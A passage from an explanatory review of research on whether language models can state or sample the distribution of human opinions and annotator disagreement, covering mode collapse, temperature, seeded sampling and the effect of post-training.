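In one prompt, the researchers asked the model what percentage of annotators would give the positive label, such as "hate speech". In the other, they asked which label the majority would choose and counted the answers over 10 calls at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. Both prompts included the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree. The researchers varied the model's size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, its kind of reasoning, the dataset, and whether the prompt contained five worked examples. This gave 120 pairs of results that differed only in how the model expressed its prediction.

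Stated percentages had the higher variance correlation in 95.0 percent of the pairs. They were closer to the human split in 92.5 percent of pairs on the random samples and 98.3 percent on the contested ones. The table shows the random-sample results for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answering without examples or written reasoning.

| Dataset | Variance correlation, stated | Variance correlation, sampled | Distance, stated | Distance, sampled |
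|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.337 | 0.074 | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.171 | 0.024 | 0.263 | 0.412 |
| Positive emotion | 0.241 | 0.006 | 0.221 | 0.291 |
| Negative emotion | 0.409 | 0.043 | 0.245 | 0.367 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.126 | 0.014 | 0.258 | 0.393 |

The variance correlations are the best evidence that the model can partly predict which texts people will dispute, because a program that always answers "50/50" can't get a positive correlation. The correlations are modest, though, and small models that Ni and colleagues trained on at most 2,000 labelled items did better on four of the five datasets. On hate speech, one of these small models reached a variance correlation of 0.554, compared with 0.461 for the best language model using stated percentages. The exception was chatbot preferences, where the same small model reached 0.020 and the best language model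 reached 0.230.

The 98.3 percent on the contested samples is less impressive than it looks. The minority always had at least a third of the votes, so always guessing 50/50 would never be off by more than 0.167. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama's stated percentages were off by 0.273 and its sampled answers by 0.467. Across all models and prompts, only a few of the 150 distances for stated percentages were below 0.167.

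Choosing items because a few annotators split on them also exaggerates how contested they are. If 80 percent of a large population would call a post harmless, five randomly chosen annotators will divide 3 to 2 about a quarter of the time. On those posts, a model that correctly estimates 80/20 scores worse than one that always guesses 50/50.

Worked examples were less reliable here than in the survey tests, where they helped nearly every model. They reduced the distance in 80 percent of settings on the random sample of hate-speech posts, but increased it in every setting on chatbot preferences. Larger models picked the majority's label more accurately in 87 percent of settings, but came closer to the annotators' split on contested items in only 57 percent.

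### The sampled prompt asked for the majority's label

The sampled answers came from a prompt to predict "how the majority of human annotators will label the post". Suppose annotators divide 60/40 on a post and a model can predict this exactly. The model should write 60 when prompted for the percentage, and should give the majority's label on all 10 calls when prompted for that label. Both answers are correct, but the first has a distance of 0 from the human split and the second a distance of 0.40.

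Much of the advantage of stated percentages on the contested samples therefore comes from the design. A model that always named the majority label would still be 0.33 to 0.50 away from the human split, and its variance correlation would be undefined.

Sampled answers did better at identifying the majority's label, which is what their prompt asked for. Ni and colleagues measured this with F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. Stated percentages scored higher in only 28.3 percent of the pairs. Someone who needs a single label for each text would usually do better to ask for that label.

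Ten identical answers in this experiment are no evidence about whether the model itself was undecided, because the prompt didn't ask for its own view of the post. The model should name the majority's label every time, whether it has a firm view or none.

When the answers do vary, the most likely reason is uncertainty about which side the majority took. That uncertainty should be greatest when the vote is close, so the variation could still help to identify disputed texts. It did for the 8-billion-parameter chat model on hate speech. Without examples or written reasoning, its sampled answers had a variance correlation of 0.357, compared with 0.283 for its stated percentages. In 95 percent of the pairs, however, stated percentages had the higher correlation.

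### What reasoning changed

Ni and colleagues mainly asked whether reasoning helps a model predict disagreement. Ordinary chat models can answer at once or write out their reasoning step by step first. Reasoning models always write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers train them on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The study paired five chat models with reasoning models built on the same underlying models. The largest pair was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters each.

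With written reasoning, the chat models' stated percentages came closer to the human split in 72 percent of 50 settings on the random samples and 70 percent on the contested ones. The reasoning models had mixed results on the random samples, and on the contested samples they were closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18 percent of settings. Forcing the reasoning models to reason longer, by replacing their end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait", rarely made a significant difference.

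The 18 percent figure comes from a demanding comparison, since it matches the individual results if we compare each reasoning model with the better of its chat partner's two results, with and without written reasoning. The reasoning models were closer in 11 of the 50 settings when compared with chat models that also wrote out their reasoning, and in about half when compared with chat models that answered at once. Writing out reasoning therefore doesn't seem to hurt on contested items, and the extra training is a more likely cause of the reasoning models' worse results. But the study doesn't isolate that training. Four of the five reasoning models are "distilled", meaning that DeepSeek trained them to imitate R1's outputs and didn't put them through R1's own training on checkable tasks.

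The reasoning models weren't clearly worse at identifying which texts people would dispute. On the random samples, they had a higher average variance correlation than chat models with written reasoning on four of the five datasets, though some differences were tiny. Their weakness on the contested samples looks more like overconfidence.

Ni and colleagues read 40 hate-speech posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave very different estimates of how annotators would split. V3's estimate was nearer to an even split on 87.5 percent of them. R1 tended to apply the guidelines as if every annotator would read them the same way. For example, it didn't count "the left" as a protected group, while V3's reasoning included the possibility that people on the left might find a post offensive. V3 may be better at modeling how annotators differ, but any model whose estimates are nearer to an even split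 will score better on items selected for disagreement.

### A study in which sampling came closer

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, got the opposite result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They took 101 texts from each of three English datasets: tweets about Brexit and immigration, conversations between people and chatbots, and tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19. Annotators had judged whether each text was hateful, abusive or offensive, depending on the dataset.

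A direct prompt told the model to assign probabilities to the two labels. For sampling, a second prompt asked whether the text was, for example, hate speech, and allowed only "yes" or "no". The researchers repeated this question 10 times at each of three temperatures. The second prompt asked for the model's own judgment, unlike the one Ni and colleagues used for sampling.

On the Brexit tweets, the direct estimates differed from the annotators' split by 0.36 on average, and the sampled answers differed by 0.12 to 0.13. Sampling was also closer on the other two datasets at every temperature. Pavlovic and Poesio attribute this mainly to texts on which all the annotators agreed. Ten identical answers can match a unanimous vote exactly, but a cautious direct estimate of 80/20 is off by 0.20.

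### Do unanimous texts explain the result?

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a share $u$ of the texts is unanimous and annotators split 60/40 on the rest. Let the stated shares be off by 0.20 on unanimous texts and 0.05 on contested ones. Let the sampled answers always be the majority's label, so they are off by 0 on unanimous texts and 0.40 on contested ones. The average distances are then

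$$\text{stated}=0.20u+0.05(1-u),\qquad \text{sampled}=0.40(1-u)$$

These are equal when $u = 0.35/0.55$, or about 64 percent. Above that threshold, sampling has the smaller average distance, even though the stated shares are far better on every contested text. Two of the three datasets are above it. The table compares the calculation with what Pavlovic and Poesio measured.

| Dataset | Unanimous texts | Stated, calculated | Direct, measured | Sampled, calculated | Sampled, measured |
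|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 86% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Brexit tweets | 69% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Tweets on three topics | 42% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.22–0.26 |

The calculation fits the sampled answers surprisingly well, though partly by luck, because real contested texts don't all split 60/40 and GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't always pick the majority's label. The effect of temperature also fits, because more varied answers help only where annotators disagree. Raising the temperature from near 0 to 2 made the sampled answers more varied, which reduced their distance on the tweets about three topics from 0.26 to 0.22. On the chatbot conversations, where annotators agree more, it increased the distance from 0.08 to 0.10.

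For the direct estimates, unanimous texts can't be the whole explanation, because the calculation works only on the chatbot conversations. On the Brexit tweets, it predicts that sampling will be closer by just 0.03, but the measured difference was more than 0.20. On the tweets about three topics, where annotators agreed fully on only 42 percent of texts, it wrongly predicts that the stated shares will be closer.

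The direct estimates often favoured the wrong label. In an earlier paper, *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (2024), Pavlovic and Poesio used the direct method on the full test sets and found that the model's answers clustered at 20/80 and 80/20. If at least 60 percent of annotators agree, an 80/20 estimate that favours the right label is off by at most 0.20, while one that favours the wrong label is off by 0.80 on a unanimous text. An average distance of 0.36 is hard to explain unless many estimates favoured the wrong label.

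When Pavlovic and Poesio reduced each estimate to a single label, between 91 and 100 percent of the model's errors on the three English datasets were texts it labelled offensive or abusive when most annotators hadn't.

The model made far fewer mistakes of this size when it answered yes or no. Ten wrong answers on a text whose annotators all agreed give a distance of 1. The average distance on the Brexit tweets was 0.13, so this could have happened on at most 13 percent of them.

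On the most contested dataset, the direct estimates matched the amount of disagreement about as well as the sampled answers did. Their entropy differed from the annotators' by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 for the sampled answers. Their larger distance from the annotators on that dataset came more from favouring the wrong label than from getting the amount of disagreement wrong.

### The prompt, the annotators and the model

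The wording of the direct prompt may have contributed to these errors. It told the model to act as an expert annotator "who considers multiple worldviews and cultural nuances" and to assign probabilities to the labels, but it didn't mention the share of annotators who would choose each one. A reader could easily take this as a request for the model's own confidence that the text is offensive, in which case the study didn't test a verbalized distribution of annotators' labels.

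The wording of the prompt can matter a lot. In the earlier paper, Pavlovic and Poesio tried the direct prompt in English and in Arabic on a fourth dataset, of Arabic texts. With the Arabic prompt, the estimates favoured "sexist" for every text in the test set, which didn't happen with the English prompt.

The small number of annotators also makes cautious estimates look less accurate than they are. Most of the chatbot conversations had only two or three. If 20 percent of people would call a text abusive, two random annotators will agree 68 percent of the time, and three will all agree 52 percent of the time. When they all agree, the dataset records a unanimous vote, and an 80/20 estimate usually counts as an error of 0.20 even though it is exactly right for the wider population. The 86 percent figure for these conversations therefore probably overstates how often people would agree.

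GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and GPT-3.5 had the weakest stated percentages of the five models in the survey tests by Meister and colleagues. The smallest chat model that Ni and colleagues tested sometimes gave a similar result. Without examples or written reasoning, its stated percentages on the random sample of hate-speech posts were 0.290 away from the human split, while its sampled answers were 0.158 away. On the same posts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better with stated percentages, which were 0.238 away, than with sampled answers, which were 0.263 away. Perhaps a model needs a certain level of ability before its stated percentages are more accurate than its sampled answers.

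The two studies differ in their models, prompts and datasets, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. Ni and colleagues provide the stronger evidence about stated percentages, because they tested many more models and their prompt asked explicitly for the share of annotators. Their random samples also included many texts on which annotators agreed, and stated percentages were still closer in 92.5 percent of the pairs.

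## Models that can describe a distribution but not draw from it

A model that gives the same answer on every call may have misjudged how people answer, or it may be unable to give answers in a chosen proportion. Survey questions can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what split the model would produce if it could vary its answers freely. Jang and colleagues therefore put the split in the prompt. They told GPT-4o, for example, to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, and made 200 calls at temperature 1. Meister and colleagues had tried something similar with a biased coin, but Jang and colleagues did much more to look for the cause and a remedy.

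### Drawing from stated odds

The table shows the percentage of calls in which each model gave its most frequent answer. If a model followed the prompt, its percentage would be close to the value in the second column.

| Target in the prompt | Correct | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | 70 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 83 | 99 | 99 |
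| "5" 70%, "4" 30% | 70 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Three answers, 50/30/20 | 50 | 98 | 95 | 100 | 99 | 66 | 72 |
| "1" 50%, "5" 50%, never 2, 3 or 4 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 95 | 95 | 78 | 79 |
| Five answers, 40/30/15/10/5 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 61 | 87 |
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 20 | 94 | 46 | 100 | 94 | 61 | 86 |

GPT-4o gave the same answer in at least 98 percent of calls on each of the first five targets. Its answer did depend on the prompt, since swapping the odds to 30/70 changed it from A on all 200 calls to B on all 200. On the fourth target, it avoided 2, 3 and 4 as instructed, but it also never answered 5.

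The collapse is less complete in some newer models. GPT-5.4 came within 7 points of the first target but was 45 points off the three-way one. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) prompted Google's models to inspect one of four computer servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had one server that they inspected only about 0.1 percent of the time.

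Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked each of 11 models for 1,000 random draws from each of 15 distributions, one draw per call, and used a statistical test to compare the results with genuine random draws. Ten of the models failed on every distribution. A test with 1,000 draws can detect quite small errors, but many of these errors were large. On a 70/30 choice, seven of the 11 models were off by about 0.3, the error they would have if they always gave the more likely answer, while one model came within 0.02.

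### Why temperature doesn't repair it

For a 70/30 split, the odds between the two answers, $e^{d/T}$, have to equal 7/3, so the temperature has to be

$$T=\frac{d}{\ln(7/3)}$$

On the 70/30 prompt, Jang and colleagues measured a score gap $d$ of 14.75. That gap gives the temperature of about 17, which is far above the limit of 2.

Removing the limit wouldn't help much, because each target needs a different temperature. The gap between the top two answers on the 50/30/20 target was 3.75, so getting their odds right would take a temperature of about 7. The 40/30/15/10/5 target would take a temperature of more than 55. No finite temperature produces an even split if there is any gap. A user would also need to know the right distribution to choose the temperature, and could then draw from that distribution with an ordinary random-number generator.

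High temperatures also make tokens that aren't valid answers more likely. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10, but the answers still didn't fit the target distributions, and the models often failed to put a number where the prompt required one.

Stating the odds made the collapse worse. Without them, the gap between A and B in GPT-4o was 6.5, less than half as large. Together with the swap test, this suggests that the model treats the larger percentage as a sign that A is correct, which makes it more likely to write A.

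### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues next tried ten prompts on GPT-4o, using five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. Eight of the prompts asked for one answer per call, and two asked for the whole distribution.

| What the prompt asked for | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| One answer, with no further help | 0.52 |
| One answer, after a report of the model's earlier results | 0.47 |
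| One answer, after the user apologizes for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One answer, after a report about "the assistant" in the third person | 0.50 |
| One answer, after a warning about the collapse | 0.52 |
| One answer, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One answer, after imagining a draw step by step | 0.43 |
| One answer, calculated from a random number | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
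| The probabilities of the answers | 0.03 |

The single-answer prompts missed by more than 0.20 in 38 of 40 cases. The exceptions were the step-by-step prompt on the fair coin (0.11) and the warning prompt on the 70/30 choice (0.125).

In its successful list of 20 answers, GPT-4o seems to write out a sequence with the right proportions, which is another way of describing the distribution. The answers aren't really 20 draws, because they came in almost the same order on each of ten calls, which would practically never happen by chance. For the fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. When the researchers shortened the list to one answer, the distances rose back to between 0.30 and 0.60. With two answers, the pooled results for the fair coin were exactly even.

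For the last prompt, an outside program drew 200 answers from the probabilities GPT-4o had written. Even with exactly the right probabilities, 200 draws would be an average of about 0.04 from these targets, so a distance of 0.03 is as good as anyone could expect.

### Reasoning through a random draw

One of the failed prompts gave GPT-4o a procedure that programmers use for random draws. To choose A with 70 percent probability, a program picks a number $u$ at random between 0 and 1, then answers A if $u$ is below 0.70 and B otherwise. GPT-4o wrote down the $u$ it picked, so Jang and colleagues could see which step went wrong.

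On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's numbers weren't random and ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. Because all of them are below 0.70, the correct answer was always A, which the model gave every time. On two of the five-way targets, it also failed to apply the rule. For the evenly divided one, its answer matched the option corresponding to $u$ in only 37.5 percent of calls.

GPT-4o did no better when asked only for a random number. It picked 42 in 78 percent of calls that asked for a whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it avoided 42 but picked 37 in 52 percent of calls.

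Gu and colleagues found that models can do the arithmetic needed to draw from a distribution but need a source of randomness. When each prompt included a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters correctly converted it into draws from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. Some models could even work through the code of a random-number generator without running it, as long as the prompt gave them a different starting number, or seed, on each call. When they had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and their draws were biased again.

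Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked models for coin flips at 101 different odds and varied the length of the written reasoning from nothing to 500 words. Longer reasoning helped Llama 3.1 70B slightly and gave the other models no consistent improvement. It did help to flip a coin outside the model and ask the model only whether to accept the result, which reduced Llama's average distance from the stated odds from 0.20 to 0.06.

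But a model can also produce some randomness itself. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters first and calculate the answer from it. The models often added up the characters' numerical codes, divided by the number of options and used the remainder to choose one. Without the string, GPT-4o's answers on a 30/70 choice had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.117 from the target, exactly the score for choosing the 70% option every time. The string reduced the divergence to 0.010, an error of roughly 12 or 13 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as a real random-number generator.

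The string works because it combines many small random choices. Suppose each character's code is odd 90 percent of the time, and the model chooses between two answers by whether the sum of the codes is odd or even. One character gives a 90/10 split, but 20 characters that vary independently give a split of about 50.6/49.4. A single number such as $u$ depends on far fewer choices, so a bias in any of them has a much larger effect.

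The method still depends on the strings varying enough. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters, which biased its draws. Misaki and Akiba also found that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters often couldn't do the calculation. Even so, their results show that Jang and colleagues' title, which says that these models "cannot" sample, is too strong. The models can't sample reliably by simply giving an answer, which is how nearly all simulated surveys use them.

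### Personas on 100 Pew questions

To see how the problem affects surveys, Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from OpinionQA, each with five ordered answers. They described 100 people to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked how each person would answer every question. The pooled answers differed from the real human distribution by 0.46 on average. When they instead asked GPT-4o once per question for the population's distribution, without personas, the difference was 0.22.

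To test whether the choice of invented respondents explained the result, the researchers sampled 100 of the actual Pew respondents to each question and described them to the model in the same way. The distance was 0.48, slightly worse than with the invented respondents, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Each persona's answers also varied little when a question was repeated. The researchers ran 100 pairs of a persona and a question 50 times each. The answer was the same on all 50 runs for 57 of the pairs, and on more than 90 percent of runs for 80 of them. Real people who share these six characteristics often disagree, and most of that disagreement is missing from the simulated answers.

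Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's description was least accurate, it was closer to the human split than the personas were, at 0.34 compared with 0.49. Selecting questions this way puts the description at a disadvantage, so the result suggests that its advantage isn't limited to questions whose results the model can predict well.

### Varying the order and wording

Some simulations need an answer from each individual, which a single distribution can't provide. For these, Jang and colleagues kept the personas but randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. There were 36 combinations, but each persona still needed only one call per question. The distance fell by 21 percent, from 0.46 to 0.36, which closed a little over 40 percent of the gap between using personas and asking the model to describe the distribution.

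On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the order of the options achieved 60 percent of the improvement, and changing only the wording achieved 56 percent. Moving the persona added almost nothing. Trivial changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt weren't enough, producing only 13 percent of the improvement.

Almost any added variety brings a collapsed distribution closer to the human split, so this improvement is hard to interpret. Meister and colleagues found that a flat guess was 0.363 away from the human split in their tests, about the same as the improved personas, although on different questions. The persona researchers therefore checked whether the new variation followed real differences between groups. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans had the right direction on 76 percent of the 25 questions with enough data, up from 64 percent, a difference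 of only three questions. In two smaller Qwen models, the pooled answers were also closer to the distribution the same model had stated than to a flat guess.

The method is less reliable when a question has only two possible answers. On eight such questions, it increased the distance for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.15 to 0.22.

### Is the description just a copy?

The near-perfect descriptions in the controlled test can't show that GPT-4o has any information about how people disagree. The 70/30 split was in the prompt, so GPT-4o only had to copy it.

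This objection doesn't apply to the survey questions, because their prompts contained no percentages to copy. GPT-4o may have seen some of Pew's published results in training, but even recalled results would convey more about people than its simulated answers did. The distance of 0.22 is also far from the near-zero distance that copying would produce, and it is a more realistic measure of how well the model can describe opinion than the 0.03 from the controlled test.

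The survey test also has a weakness, because its persona prompts asked how one person would answer, and a sensible reply is the most likely answer for someone of that description. A model could give that reply 50 times even if it were able to vary it. That explanation doesn't apply when the controlled test stated the odds, because the prompt explicitly asked for A 70 percent of the time. Neither test is convincing alone, but each addresses the main objection to the other.

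### What identical verdicts can show

If GPT-4o answers 40 times out of 40 that it was wrong for the woman to keep quiet about the affair, that is only weak evidence that it holds a firm view. A perfect sampler that leaned 70/30 would give 40 identical answers less than once in a million attempts, but GPT-4o gave 200 identical answers when the prompt explicitly set the odds at 70/30. We should expect roughly this result from it whether its leaning is strong or weak. The identical verdicts aren't evidence of indecision either, since a model with a firm view would answer the same way.

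The problem is clearest on prompts that don't call for an opinion. When Jang and colleagues removed the odds from the two-answer prompt, GPT-4o still chose A on all 200 calls.

Unanimous answers from GPT-5.4 may be more informative. It answered A 77 percent of the time on the 70/30 target, and at that rate 40 identical answers in a row would occur only about once in 35,000 attempts. This inference assumes that a model's behavior with stated odds carries over to moral questions, which these experiments didn't test.

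Varying a prompt is a better test of whether a model has a settled view than repeating it. In the survey test, varying the order and wording raised the average entropy of a persona's answers from 0.145 to 0.562 nats. For a question with two answers, that would be a change from a 97/3 split to a 75/25 split. Much of the apparent firmness therefore came from repeating the same prompt. Even when the answer stays the same after the options are reversed and the question is reworded, the model may be turning a slight preference into the same answer every time.

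## Base models compared with post-trained models

Nearly all the models in the experiments so far were assistants. An assistant starts as a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and then goes through *post-training*. Post-training could change how a model answers, how well it states percentages, or both. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested the two measures on three base models and their post-trained versions.

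They used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey, each with four possible answers. They asked about Americans in general and about six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For the sampled answers, each model wrote 100 free-text replies per question, which a second model sorted into Pew's categories. The base models continued an interview transcript, in which the participant might already have said "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were instructed to answer as a survey participant. The researchers set these models' temperature to 1.5 and, for Americans in general, asked for replies covering the full range of opinion, both of which encouraged variety.

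The post-trained models gave their stated percentages by filling in a share for each option, and the base models gave theirs by completing a sentence that introduced an estimated distribution. The table gives the total variation distance from the human split, averaged over the seven conditions.

| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
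| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The post-trained models' sampled answers were further from people's than the base models' were in all three pairs and all seven conditions. Their stated percentages were better in the two larger pairs and slightly worse in the 7B pair. Claude Opus 4.6, whose base model isn't public, had the best stated percentages, at 0.142.

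The base models' samples were still not very accurate. A flat guess scores 0.271, about the same as the largest base model, and the base models beat it in only 11 of 21 combinations of model and condition. Sampling noise explains a little of the error, since even a perfect sampler would be off by about 0.07 with 100 draws.

Base models look better on Wasserstein distance, which penalizes near misses less. Their samples scored between 0.415 and 0.457, compared with 0.582 for the flat guess. All three base models matched people more closely when their answers were sampled than when they stated percentages. The difference was small for two of them but large for the 7B model (0.415 with samples, 0.605 with stated percentages). The usual advantage of stated percentages may therefore depend on post-training.

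The sorting step could have favoured the base models because their replies were often messy. The second model couldn't use 13 to 21 percent of them, and mistakes in sorting the rest would make the answers look more varied. But when the researchers skipped the sorting and read option probabilities instead, base models still did better at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The post-trained models' replies also had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases as the base models' replies.

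### How each kind of model treats groups

A survey simulation should also reproduce the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between the sampled answers for every pair of the six groups and compared it with the distance between the same groups' human answers. The differences averaged about 70 percent of the human ones in the base models and were about twice as large as the human ones in the post-trained models.

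The base models were also better at predicting which groups differ most. The rank correlation with the human distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained ones. These correlations use only six groups, so they are rough.

The 70 percent figure may be too high. Two batches of 100 answers from the same four-way distribution would differ by about 0.1 through chance alone, so a base model that ignored the group would still seem to distinguish between groups. The correlations suggest that the base models did respond to the group, but perhaps less than the average implies.

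The doubling can occur even if the model's estimates of each group's views are accurate. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a tax, a distance of 0.20. If the model's answers collapse to each group's majority answer, every simulated Democrat will support the tax and every simulated Republican will oppose it, which raises the distance to 1. If both groups had the same majority answer, collapse would erase the difference between them.

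### The loss of spread at each stage

The Pew comparison covers only the start and end of post-training. Jang and colleagues looked at the stages in between, using prompts that stated the odds. Their five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. The average distance from these targets would be 0.54 for a model that always gave a most likely answer and 0.18 for one that always chose evenly among the options.

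The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.19 to 0.20. Their post-trained versions scored 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54, so Qwen's collapse was complete. The base models weren't good samplers either, because although they followed the 70/30 odds fairly well, they missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. On average, they did only slightly better on those targets than choosing evenly among the five options would. Much of their advantage over the post-trained models may come simply from giving varied answers.

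The developers of OLMo-2 released a version of the model after each stage of training, and its error rose every time:

- The base model had an average distance of 0.236.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies to instructions, the distance was 0.321.
- Training on preferences between pairs of replies raised it to 0.411.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 0.442.

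Because each stage builds on the previous one, these figures don't tell us what any stage would do alone.

More training doesn't always reduce spread. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the Qwen assistant, but its developers trained it further on trillions of tokens of non-instruction text and code. It scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of instruction training directly. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor $\alpha$, and added the result back to the base model:

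$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

A factor of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning. The table shows the average distance from the five targets.

| Factor | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
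| Qwen2.5, base to assistant | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

As the factor rose from 0 to 1.25, the average probability of the top answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen.

In the earlier comparisons, the base models saw three worked examples, while the post-trained models received only a question in chat format. This experiment also removes that difference by giving every version the same prompt with examples. The fully tuned OLMo-2 scored 0.317 with this prompt and 0.321 in chat format, so the format accounts for very little of its increase. Qwen scored 0.459 with this prompt and 0.540 in chat format, so the format could account for about a quarter of its increase.

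Models could already describe a distribution before post-training. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 answers, Llama's base model had an average distance of 0.08 and its post-trained version 0.06. Those prompts contained the odds. The Pew prompts didn't, but two of the three base models still stated percentages that were better than a flat guess.

### Agreed and contested questions

Losing spread in a model's answers should matter most on questions that divide people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 pairs of base and post-trained models and human answers from 20 datasets. A perfect match with the human answers scores 100, and a guess that gives every option equal probability averages 0. The paper grouped questions by normalized entropy, the entropy of the human answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options.

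Post-training added up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement increased ($r=-0.942$) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76/24 split between two answers. On more evenly divided questions, the base models scored higher.

However, Hu and colleagues used option probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the post-trained ones. They chose the method better suited to each kind of model, so the comparison changes both the training and the method. It can't show how post-training affects either measure alone, and it doesn't test the post-trained models' sampled answers.

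The pattern could also arise if the base models had learned nothing special about contested questions. If their option probabilities were fairly flat, they would do well on those questions for the same reason that a flat guess does. None of the base models scored above 16 overall, so they weren't much better than a flat guess.

A statistical analysis in the paper splits the effect of post-training into a gain of 6.46 points that doesn't depend on entropy and a loss of 1.74 points from less spread-out predictions. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to better instruction-following, but it also includes any benefit of switching to stated percentages. The loss suggests that stated percentages can also be too concentrated.

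Small models were again an exception to the overall benefit. The 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2 scored higher before post-training than after. In the Pew test, only the 7B pair's stated percentages didn't improve, so small models may not get enough better at estimating to make up for the sharper predictions.

### Do raters prefer typical text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that the people who rate models' replies cause much of the collapse. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward typical replies, a model trained on their ratings will learn to give the most typical reply, even when others are just as good.

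The argument starts with a formula for the reward that a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real usefulness, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the base model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The $\alpha$ in this formula is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and has nothing to do with the factor in the weight experiment. (The full formula also has a noise term, which is the same for every reply and cancels out.)

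Preference training raises the expected reward but penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting the reward gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their original probabilities to the power $\gamma$. This has the same effect as dividing the temperature by $\gamma$.

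To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured typicality with two base models, which gave estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 for $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and an assumed $\beta$ of 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 split into about 94/6.

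That calculation works for a single-token answer. The effect should be much weaker for longer replies, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply. For a 100-token reply, the same numbers give a $\gamma$ of only about 1.06. Even among equally correct replies, the more typical ones may also have been clearer and so more useful, which would give raters a good reason to prefer them.

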